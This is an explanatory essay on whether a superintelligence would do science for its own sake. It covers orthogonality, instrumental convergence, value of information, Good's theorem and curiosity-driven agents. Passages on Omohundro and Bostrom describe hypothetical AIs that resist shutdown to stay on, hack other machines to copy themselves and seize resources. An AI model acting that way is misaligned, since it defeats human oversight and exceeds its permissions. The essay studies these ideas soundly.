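# Would a superintelligence pursue scientific discovery by default, and what would open-ended inquiry imply?

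## The claim and what "by default" could mean

A superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including scientific research. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, a passage Vernor Vinge quotes in *The coming technological singularity*. Some people expect that such a system would, without being told to, work out what dark matter is, how life began and whether anything lives on other planets.

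In its strongest form, the claim is roughly that a superintelligence, left alone, would take up the unsolved problems of physics, chemistry and biology and keep working on them for as long as any remained. The argument for it has three parts. First, a mind needs an accurate picture of the world to act well in it, and a more capable mind can do more with a better picture. Second, today's AI systems learn from an enormous record of human writing, a good part of it by people who prized discovery. Third, humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, do science, sometimes unpaid and at great personal sacrifice.

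The claim depends heavily on the words "for as long as any remained", which describe open-ended inquiry, meaning research with no fixed question, budget or stopping point. An agent could do a great deal of research without any of it being open-ended.

### Goals, and whether intelligence supplies them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. For example, a woman might study soil chemistry because soils fascinate her, while her neighbour reads the same textbook to grow better tomatoes. The two may be hard to tell apart for months, but the neighbour stops reading once the tomatoes thrive. In this literature, a system "wants" something if it reliably picks the actions that it predicts will bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

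The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes two theses about the goals of such systems in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill does not determine which ends a system pursues. He imagines, for example, a superintelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

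One objection is that a mind that understood everything would also understand that knowledge is worth having, and would therefore seek it. Bostrom's answer to a similar argument about morality applies here too. It does not depend on David Hume's view that action requires a desire as well as beliefs. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those particular beliefs, or its makeup might be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom is also willing to grant that the sand-counter falls short of rationality in some richer sense. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and argued that such a preference is irrational. The man could still be a superb planner, and a forecast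 of what a machine will do depends on its planning and its goals, whether or not they are rational in that richer sense.

This seems right, but it shows only that a sand-counting superintelligence could exist, not how many of the systems people actually build would be like it. Bostrom also cautions that the orthogonality thesis does not make every goal easy to install in practice. The thesis defeats the argument that intelligence automatically brings curiosity, but curiosity might still come from something else. Bostrom does put scientific curiosity first in a list of human values that nobody should simply assume a superintelligence will share, and he thinks a system that cares only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about those values.

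He also explains why the assumption is tempting, using an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Covers of old pulp magazines showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated her attractiveness as a fact about her that any creature would notice, when it was a fact about the men who bought the magazine. It is easy to make the same mistake with the word "interesting". The origin of life interests many people, but it doesn't follow that it would interest any mind clever enough to understand the question.

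Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would adopt many of the same instrumental goals. The sand-counter and a machine that calculates pi have unrelated final goals, but neither can make progress once someone switches it off, so each has a reason to stay on. Bostrom's list of such instrumental goals also includes knowledge and technology, which is the first real support for the claim about science.

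### Four routes to doing science

A superintelligence might do science because research is useful for its other goals, because training left it with an interest in research, because its designers made knowledge its goal, or because people ordered it to. "By default" means something different in each case, and people who argue about the claim can easily switch from one meaning to another.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, whose work on the subject preceded Bostrom's, gave "by default" its most useful technical sense. He wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI, which, as Bostrom quotes him, are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Research as a means to some other goal fits that definition well. A machine with the final goal of making paperclips has reason to study metallurgy, so it would take an interest in the subject unless someone took steps to prevent it.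 But the tendency covers only subjects that bear on paperclips. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason. Nearly everyone files a tax return, for good instrumental reasons, but nobody says that humans have a drive to file tax returns. In the standard formal model, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions. If microbes under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa make no difference to paperclip production, the machine has no reason to look for them.

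A superintelligence might also acquire a taste for inquiry through training. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for solving problems. If investigation helped a system earn those rewards, the finished system might pursue it for its own sake, even if nobody intended this. Here "by default" means "as the ordinary result of the methods in use". Whether the claim is true in this sense is an empirical question, and the answer could change with the methods. The closest idea in Bostrom's paper is what he calls predictability through inheritance. A superintelligence that engineers derived from a detailed copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, although he warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt them. A system trained on human text is not a copy of any person, so human curiosity is weaker evidence that it would be curious than it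 is for a system derived from a brain copy.

Designers could also try to make knowledge the final goal. Elon Musk has argued for something close to this because, he says, a curious AI would want to keep humanity around. A system with this goal would inquire without prompting, and in that sense by default. But the claim would be false of superintelligences in general, since the result depends on somebody choosing that goal and managing to install it. Bostrom likewise holds that any forecast based on the designers' intentions is only as good as their ability to give the system a goal that remains fixed.

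Finally, people could tell the system to do science, in which case "by default" is a forecast about people. Whoever controls the first superintelligence will very probably want new medicines and better batteries, and will set it to work on them unless something stops them. I. J. Good's last invention is valuable to its owners on this assumption. The forecast is plausible, but we can't infer from it what the system would do if its owners stopped giving instructions. If the system wants anything here, it wants to carry out the instruction, and the research is again a means. But people choose the questions here, unlike in the case of the paperclip maker's metallurgy, and they can choose them very loosely. If they told the system to find out whatever there is to find out, an observer could hardly distinguish its behaviour from curiosity, at least until somebody withdrew the instruction.

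Only a trained taste or a designed goal, then, would lead a superintelligence to value inquiry for its own sake. One that did science only because it was useful or because it was told to could still produce more in a year than humanity has in its history, and the difference in motive may not matter much to someone waiting for a cure. But it matters a good deal to whether we should expect a superintelligence to go on to questions with no bearing on anyone's plans. The routes can also mix, since a company that trains a system to do research on command may unintentionally teach it to like research.

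### What earlier writers expected

The expectation that a vast mind would spend its time on knowledge is older than modern AI, and its best-known source is the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson wrote *Time without end* (1979) in response to a remark by another physicist, Steven Weinberg, that the more comprehensible the universe becomes, the more pointless it seems. He estimated how long life and communication could continue in a universe that expands forever, assuming living things could adapt to ever lower temperatures, and concluded that such a universe need not end in permanent inactivity. He argued that nobody can calculate the distant future of the universe without including intelligent life, or include intelligent life without asking what its values and purposes may be.

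In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the science journalist John Horgan collected several answers to that question. The novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a cosmic mind as an artist whose works are universes. The physicist Frank Tipler held that a godlike machine at the end of time would resurrect, in a kind of simulated paradise, every creature that ever lived. Stanislaw Lem, in the novel *Solaris*, suggested that a superior mind would be inscrutable. Horgan prefers the view he attributes to Dyson, that the cosmic mind would be a scientist. But he finds it hard to picture such a being bothering with physics puzzles, and guesses that it would ponder its own origin.

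Dyson's own words are more cautious than this. In the passage Horgan draws on, from the 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions*, Dyson asks what mind will choose to do when it controls the universe, and he says we cannot hope to answer. He writes, in the extract reproduced as *Freeman Dyson on human potential*, that we can no more expect to understand the thoughts of such a mind than a monarch butterfly can understand ours. Horgan adds the word "definitively" when he reports that we cannot answer the question. On this point Dyson sounds much more like Lem than like someone predicting that such a mind would be a scientist.

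The better evidence for Horgan's reading is his 1993 interview with Dyson, though his two accounts of it differ in tone. In the Scientific American article, Dyson "expressed confidence" that the quest for knowledge would never end. In the fuller profile by Horgan (2024), *Freeman Dyson’s Disturbing Scientific Theology*, Dyson replies "I hope so!" and adds that it is the kind of world he would like to live in. Dyson argued that physics might be open-ended because its laws are mathematical, and Kurt Gödel proved that mathematics always contains questions that a given set of axioms cannot settle. (Dyson says "inconsistent" where he presumably means "incomplete", since Gödel's theorem is about consistent systems that are strong enough for arithmetic.) Dyson calls this idea only "sort of plausible". Even if it is true, an endless supply of unanswered questions gives no agent a reason to answer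 them.

Dyson also did not expect the questions to stay the same. He told Horgan that physics might become obsolete, and that later minds might see it as we see Greek science, as an interesting beginning that missed the main point. That is in tension with the idea of a superintelligence working through today's open problems.

Horgan (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, describes the Minds in Iain Banks's novel *Excession*, which use an invented mathematics to explore imaginary worlds and have largely lost interest in the actual one. He also discusses the physicist David Deutsch, who, in Horgan's summary, holds that our superintelligent descendants can go on discovering profound truths for ever because knowledge has no bounds. This is again a claim about what such minds could do. Horgan himself imagines a machine that tries to work out why anything exists at all,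 fails, and goes mad. He credits the idea to a drug trip in 1981 and admits that he could be wrong.

Horgan calls this genre "scientific theology", and in Scientific American's *Scientific Rebel Freeman Dyson Dies* he classes it as "ironic science, or wishful thinking". That is a fair judgment of its value as evidence. Much of the expectation that a superintelligence would pursue science comes from assuming that it could get bored, as Horgan's own question shows. He supposes that the machine already has all the power, freedom and love it could need, and asks what it will do to pass the time. But only a mind that can be bored needs to pass the time, and a machine whose goal is to count sand would still have sand to count.

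### What the companies have announced

AI companies are building systems that do research on people's orders. A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps, such as reading, coding or running experiments. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that in late October 2025 OpenAI set itself the targets of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met the first target. Its system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The target for the automated researcher is March 2028. The company added that people still set its research priorities.

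OpenAI estimated in a November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The share varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to a Russian news report on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, though one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

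Anthropic claims that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR, a nonprofit that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, 5 November). But METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

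Most of this is research on AI itself. OpenAI has also published AI-generated results in mathematics and passed others in physics and computer science to outside specialists to check and explain, as the Romanian report *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică* describes. None of this work tests whether a system would take up such problems without being asked.

The 2028 target comes closer to that question, because Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI states in *Built for broad benefit* that it intends the system to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". Such a system would still work at its owners' direction, but they would decide much less of what it studied.

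## Research as a means to other goals

Of the four routes, research as a means to something else has the best-developed theory, because statisticians and economists worked out long ago what an answer is worth to somebody with a decision to make. The value of information is how much an agent's expected result improves if it learns something before it acts. To calculate it, take each thing the agent might learn, find the best action open to it after learning that, and average the results, giving more weight to the likelier answers. Then subtract what the agent could expect from its best action if it chose now. In symbols:

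VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here, e is a possible result of the investigation, P(e) is the probability the agent gives it, a is an action, and EU(a | e) is its expected utility once the agent knows e. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, judged by the agent's goals and weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is.

### A worked example

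Suppose a machine has to choose between two technologies. A safe one yields 40 units of whatever the machine wants. An untested one yields 100 if a physics hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. The machine gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.3, so the untested technology has an expected yield of 30. Without further research, the machine would choose the safe one.

Now suppose the machine can first run a test that always gives the right answer. With probability 0.3 it will learn that the hypothesis is true and get 100, and with probability 0.7 it will learn that the hypothesis is false and fall back on 40. The average is 58, which is 18 more than 40, so the machine should be willing to give up as many as 18 units to run the test. If the hypothesis had only a 0.001 probability of being true, the average would be 40.06 and the test would be worth only 0.06.

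| Probability of the hypothesis | Best expected yield now | Expected yield with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40 | 40.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99.4 | 0.4 |

The test is worth most to the machine at a probability of 0.4, where the two technologies look equally good. An agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake would prefer to run the test at 0.5, where it is most uncertain about the physics, but this machine would value the test less there. If the untested technology could never yield more than 39, the test would be worth nothing at any probability, because the machine would use the safe technology whatever it learned.

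A small operation has good reason to ignore unlikely hypotheses when a test is worth only 0.06 units, but that value grows in proportion to the stakes. An experiment that uses 1,000 units becomes worthwhile once the machine plans to use the technology at about 16,700 times the original scale. A machine that planned to use it in a billion places would value the test at 60 million units, as much as the safe technology yields in 1.5 million of those places. So a superintelligence with very large plans might build enormous instruments to check ideas it thought almost certainly false.

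This assumes a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis has a probability of 0.3, the test is still worth 13.4. At 0.001 the test is worth nothing, and raising the stakes doesn't help. Nearly all the positive results would be false alarms, so even after a positive result the machine would put the probability below 0.01, and it would switch technologies only at 0.4. Three such tests with independent errors would be just enough, since three positive results would raise the probability to about 0.42. A large and accurate research programme into an improbable hypothesis can therefore be worthwhile even where a small one is worthless.

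### Good's theorem

The general result behind the example comes from I. J. Good, the statistician who also wrote about the ultraintelligent machine. In 1967 he proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and identifies Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage as forerunners. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should work out its chances from everything they know rather than from a single fact, such as that the champion jockey will ride it, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence.

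Good argued that more evidence lets the bettor make better choices. An agent that observes before acting can choose a separate action for each possible result, while an agent that acts now must choose one action for all of them. The agent that observes first can still choose the same action every time, so it cannot expect to do worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare it to a government that sets the best tax regime for each American state separately, which leaves residents with at least as much after-tax income overall as any single national regime would. The expected gain is greater than zero unless one action would be best whatever the agent saw.

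The proof needs several assumptions. Making the observation must take no money or time and must not require the agent to give up any other opportunity. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means that after learning e, its new probability for a hypothesis equals its old probability for that hypothesis given e. Making the observation must not change the events on which the agent's success depends. The agent must also learn exactly which one of a set of non-overlapping results has occurred.

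Ahmed and Salow doubt that real observation always meets the last condition. They imagine an unmarked clock face with a single hand that has sixty possible positions. A person glancing at it can read the position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the person learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so a bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar looks attractive but loses. The same thing happens at every position. Anyone who looks will buy a losing bet and can know this beforehand, so it's better not to look. The example works only if people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, and Ahmed and Salow admit that this is contentious. Their other counterexample is an agent that, like many people, dislikes risk in a way that expected utility theory forbids.

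*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) showed that Good's result still holds when the agent is less than certain of what it learns. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, however, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". Bostrom points out that the standard model also leaves out what other agents can see. For example, a bank clerk is no use to a robber if everyone knows that he doesn't know the combination, so learning it would put him in more danger.

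For a superintelligence, though, the most important assumption in Good's theorem is surely that gathering information takes no resources. The theorem gives it a reason to look at information already at hand. A particle accelerator takes resources to build, so whether to build one depends on the kind of calculation in the table above.

### Omohundro and Bostrom on knowledge and technology

Those calculations show when research is worth doing, but not how often it is. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that some kinds of knowledge would be worth acquiring for almost any agent, whatever its goals.

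Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with goals will tend to study how it works and look for ways to make itself better. He explains in a talk on the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns to learn faster, performs better for the rest of its existence. A change that accidentally altered its goals would also last, so the system has reason to study itself closely before changing anything. His example is a chess-playing robot that resists anyone who tries to turn it off, breaks into other machines to copy itself and steals resources, so that it can play more chess. Such a robot would have to learn a lot about computer security, and probably about people.

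*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) names four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The efficiency drive leads to atomically precise structures and reversible computation, for example, a way of computing that could in principle waste very little energy. The creativity drive leads to new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes. A machine whose only goal was to play chess might still do a great deal of mathematics, physics and materials science, because these subjects are useful for nearly any goal.

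Bostrom similarly argues that many kinds of agent would seek cognitive enhancement, meaning improvements in their own rationality and intelligence, because better thinking leads to better decisions. They would also want better technology, which at its simplest means getting more of what they value from the same inputs. He thinks a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have reason to perfect self-replicating space probes and molecular manufacturing, since both would help with an extremely wide range of goals. In his view, the case for enhancement is strongest for an agent with fairly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence, because a small lead in ability might then determine who shapes the future.

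But Bostrom allows many exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need to know things itself. Knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store, and sometimes it isn't worth keeping. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might have a final goal that involves not knowing certain facts, or it might gain by committing itself to ignorance. It might also leave a technology undeveloped because it would never use it, because development would take more resources than it returned, because the technology would violate one of its values or promises, or because the technology could threaten its own stability. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds agents whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible.

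Most of these exceptions require an unusual goal or situation, but two apply to every agent all the time. Research uses resources, and some of it is irrelevant to the agent's goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how far an agent would go in correcting its own beliefs and preferences. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for every irrationality in itself, including those that nobody is exploiting yet. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money on travel and never be better off. Bostrom argues that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves itself the effort of fixing them. Omohundro narrows the disagreement by adding that the repairs must not take too many resources. On both accounts, the agent improves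 itself only while the benefit outweighs the effort and resources required.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the arguments for such goals intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". That seems fair, because Omohundro and Bostrom describe what a good planner would have reason to do, and their conclusions apply to a real machine only to the extent that it plans that way.

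### Investigation without curiosity

People seldom plan their inquiries that way. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists "the messy case of human motivations" as one place to look for weaknesses in the theory. Curiosity is a good example. Evolution presumably favoured curious animals because what they found out was useful, yet many people now value knowledge for its own sake, including knowledge they'll never use.

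*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would probably not develop human-like curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any very capable agent would investigate things it didn't understand, since it can't steer the world without predicting it. In that sense investigation is convergent. But they think the emotion of curiosity is only one way to motivate investigation. In humans it includes an impulse to look, pleasure in following it, approval of that pleasure, and even fellow feeling for a raccoon trying to open a container in the rubbish.

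A mind could seek knowledge without delighting in discovery, they say, by estimating how valuable an answer would be and then working to find it. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without needing to enjoy winning. They think much of the argument for curious machines overlooks this possibility and assumes that a mind must either delight in discovery or have no interest in learning anything.

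They also doubt that human curiosity is an especially effective way to find useful knowledge. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning, and students today often find the correct explanation dull, although it is far more useful. Curiosity evolved long before people developed physics. It also leads people to spend hours on puzzle games.

Yudkowsky and Soares think we could not persuade a superintelligence to adopt curiosity by pointing out how enjoyable it is. They imagine a machine that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that, after a change to its design, it would be happy and would not want to change back. But it would judge the change by its present goals and reject it, because it could also predict that it would then make fewer cubes. They compare the offer of curiosity to a pill that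 makes a person feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but few people would want the pill, and someone who took it might keep opening doors and never drive anywhere.

This argument is persuasive about a machine that starts without curiosity, but less so about one that starts with it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. But if the AI valued discovery as a final goal, the reasoning about titanium cubes would count against the replacement, because the new version would make fewer discoveries of the kind the old one valued. Their suggestion works best for a machine that has an urge to explore but doesn't care about keeping it.

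Estimating the value of an answer before looking for it may not always be efficient, because the estimate itself takes work. A machine that made a full estimate before every observation would get very little done. A habit of examining anything odd would take less computation and might serve it better, and from the outside that habit begins to resemble curiosity. A machine that ran as many copies could instead have each copy act as though one hypothesis were certain, with no interest in the alternatives, while the group learned from which copies succeeded and which failed. The group would explore very well even though no single copy was curious.

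Some people object that this argument overlooks the weaker systems from which a superintelligence would develop. A superintelligence may be able to plan its way to every useful experiment, but those earlier systems could not, and a taste for novelty might have been the easiest way to train them. Yudkowsky and Soares call pure calculation the most likely outcome but not a guaranteed one, and they accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop instincts of its own. They are more confident that those instincts wouldn't match human curiosity.

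### Payoffs that nobody can foresee

A harder objection is that the most valuable discoveries are often ones whose value nobody could have estimated beforehand. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with an odd-looking patch of dirt. A person might dig there purely out of curiosity and find buried treasure, but a machine that investigated only what it expected to be useful would not dig.

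They reply that a machine can learn how often investigations that look useless turn out to be valuable. People already have instincts about this: a strange squawking noise from the bathroom makes them very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and whether their hand is still attached to their wrist doesn't make them curious at all. A machine could study past cases, form the general concept of information that turns out to be valuable for non-obvious reasons, and set a policy. It might always investigate mysterious squawking, investigate odd ground only when that took little effort, and revise the policy as results came in. Suppose that one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth 10,000 units. Each patch is then worth 10 units on average, and the machine should dig wherever digging would use less than 10 units' worth of resources, even though any given hole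 will probably be empty.

The reply refutes the claim that only a curious mind could make such discoveries, but it also partly supports the expectation that a superintelligence would do science widely. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that probes its surroundings at random, looks into minor anomalies and sets aside time for topics that seem unimportant. With enough resources, such a machine could study a great many questions with no visible bearing on its goals, and for a long time an observer might be unable to tell it from a curious one.

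However, the policy depends on how good the record of past inquiry is. A machine can estimate the average return on odd patches of dirt because people have dug up many of them. It would have much less evidence about a kind of inquiry that nobody had tried, so it could easily set the budget much too high or much too low.

### When the exploring stops

An agent also has to decide when it has learned enough. Decision theorists call this the trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option known so far). In the textbook version, a player faces a room full of levers that pay out different amounts, and she doesn't have time to try them all. Suppose she has 1,000 pulls. If she discovers a lever on pull 100 that pays one coin more than her current favourite, she gains 900 coins over the rest of the game, but if she discovers it on pull 990,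 she gains only ten. She should therefore explore early and then stick with the best lever she has found, and she should explore more when the game is longer.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making exactly the same one twice, until it expected further experiments to bring almost no improvement. It would then turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would understand that a human would get bored, but it would have no reason to care.

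Along the way, in their account, the cheesecake machine would also have explored every kind of technology that had even a slight chance of helping. Modern science is about four centuries old and has used a small part of one planet. The machine's research would last some 2,500 times as long and use a billionth of its resources, which would include at least a hundred billion stars if its galaxy resembled ours. So inquiry that is purely a means to an end can be far larger than all human science and still end.

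This deliberately simple example assumes that tastiness stays the same once the machine has learned it and that the machine does not value variety. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real systems to have far more complicated preferences, which could require much more exploration.

The single galaxy is also only an illustration. With a billion galaxies at stake, the machine in the earlier example would have given up as many as 1.5 million of them to settle a question on which it put odds of one in a thousand. How much the cheesecake machine should spend on exploring depends on how quickly the chance of finding something better falls, which nobody knows in advance. A clean switch from exploring to exploiting is also doubtful. Good's theorem implies that the machine should keep observing whatever it can without using resources, and it would travel through a great deal of unfamiliar space on its way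 to the other galaxies.

An agent with a very small goal might have more trouble stopping its research. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the machine had nothing better to do and testing didn't use up anything it valued, it would keep testing the paperclips and acquiring resources for more tests indefinitely.

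## Agents built to want knowledge for its own sake

A machine that endlessly checks its 32 paperclips is still interested only in paperclips, but computer scientists have also defined agents whose only goal is learning. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the knowledge-seeking agent, whose only final goal is to explore its world completely. It needs no teacher to decide which of its actions deserve a reward. These agents are mostly theoretical, but their exact definitions let people prove what they would do instead of guessing from what curious humans do.

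The designer first has to choose a numerical measure of knowledge for the agent to maximise. This is harder than it looks, and one of the obvious measures produces an agent that learns almost nothing.

### Writing curiosity as a formula

The simplest method rewards prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and the further off the prediction is, the larger the reward. One way to measure the error is in bits of surprise:

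surprise = log₂ (1 / probability the agent gave to what it observed)

An intrinsic reward is a training signal given for novelty, surprise or learning rather than for success at an outside task. For example, an agent can be rewarded for surprise, measured in bits. An observation it gave a probability of 1/2 yields 1 bit, and one it gave a probability of 1/8 yields 3. Familiar things become predictable and stop yielding reward, so the agent moves on to unfamiliar ones. Rewarding correct predictions would be worse, because an agent could get a perfect score by staring at a blank wall.

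But some things never become predictable, however long the agent studies them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. In the version he calls compression progress, the agent keeps a record of its observations and tries to store it in as little space as possible:

compression progress = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

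For example, a table of planetary positions takes up many pages until someone notices that the planets move in ellipses. A few numbers can then regenerate most of the table. A table of coin flips never gets shorter, so the learner gets no reward from it. The reward also depends on the learner's ability, so an agent that couldn't discover ellipses would get no reward from the planets either. A learner also has to guess where its next improvement will come from, because the reward arrives only after the learning.

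Orseau's agents start from a list of hypotheses about how their environment works. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν | h), which is its probability given the history h of everything the agent has done and seen. For any plan π, each hypothesis gives a probability ν(e | h, π) to a sequence of future observations e, up to some horizon. The weighted average of these probabilities, ξ(e | h, π), is the agent's overall forecast. The entropy-seeking agent picks the plan with the highest value of

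V_Ent(π) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, π) · log₂ [1 / ξ(e | h, π)]

This is the total surprise that the agent expects. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an equivalent formula, and Orseau also considered a similar one that uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Seeking surprise makes sense if every hypothesis is deterministic, meaning that it predicts exactly one result for each action. Any observation then refutes every hypothesis that predicted something else, and more surprising observations refute more hypotheses.

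The information-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, is designed for worlds that may contain real randomness. It maximises

V_IG(π) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σₑ ν(e | h, π) · log₂ [ν(e | h, π) / ξ(e | h, π)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far one hypothesis's forecast differs from the agent's overall forecast. The outer sum averages this over all the hypotheses, so a plan scores well if the hypotheses disagree about what it will lead to. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this score equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, where entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty in bits. This expected fall is the agent's expected information gain.

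Expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. That remaining surprise comes from randomness in the world, so in a deterministic world it is zero and the two agents behave identically.

### A coin that may have two heads

Suppose an agent has a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or fair. The probability of heads on the first flip is 3/4. Heads would yield 0.42 bits of surprise and tails would yield 2 bits, so the expected surprise is 0.81 bits.

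The information gain is the average drop in the agent's uncertainty about the coin after the flip. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Tails, which has a probability of 1/4, would prove that the coin is fair and leave no uncertainty. Heads would raise the probability of a two-headed coin only to 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits. On average 0.69 bits remain, so the flip provides 0.31 bits of information. The other half bit of surprise is noise, because there is an even chance that the coin is fair, and flipping a fair coin produces one bit of randomness that no knowledge of the coin can remove.

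| What the agent observes next | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First flip of the unknown coin | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second flip, after one head | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Any flip after a tail | 1 | 0 |
| A source known to be random | 1 | 0 |
| A coin known to be two-headed | 0 | 0 |

The two agents behave differently when they can choose between the coin and a source of random zeros and ones. An observation with two possible results can't yield more than 1 bit of surprise on average, and the random source yields that much every time. The entropy seeker therefore prefers the random source and never has a reason to stop watching it. The information seeker flips the coin. It expects to gain 0.994 bits over ten flips, out of the 1 bit there is to learn, but it loses interest as soon as it sees a tail. From then on, the entropy seeker finds the coin most attractive,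 even though there is nothing left to learn about it.

### The noisy television

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors might get more reward from watching random static on a television than from anything else around it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested curiosity-driven agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They first trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, many of them Atari games. The agents often played quite well without being rewarded for scoring points, perhaps because dying returns a player to opening screens it can already predict. To test whether randomness would distract an agent, the researchers put a television in a three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an extra action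 that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning to reach the maze's goal, though in long enough runs some agents did learn to reach it consistently.

So the television seriously distracted the agents, but not always permanently. They were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which gave them a reason to leave the television that an agent rewarded only for surprise would lack.

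A browser demonstration compares Orseau's agents more directly by having them move around a small grid where one tile near a corner produces random observations. The entropy seekers get stuck on that tile and fail to explore the rest of the grid, while the information seeker ignores it and explores normally.

The information seeker avoids the trap because one of its hypotheses is that the tile is random, and watching the tile soon makes that hypothesis very probable. A practical system has no complete list of hypotheses, and it may be unable to tell noise from a pattern too complicated for it. Leaves moving in the wind obey physical laws, but their motion may look random to a simple learner. A superintelligence would make this mistake less often, though a well-encrypted message might still look random to it.

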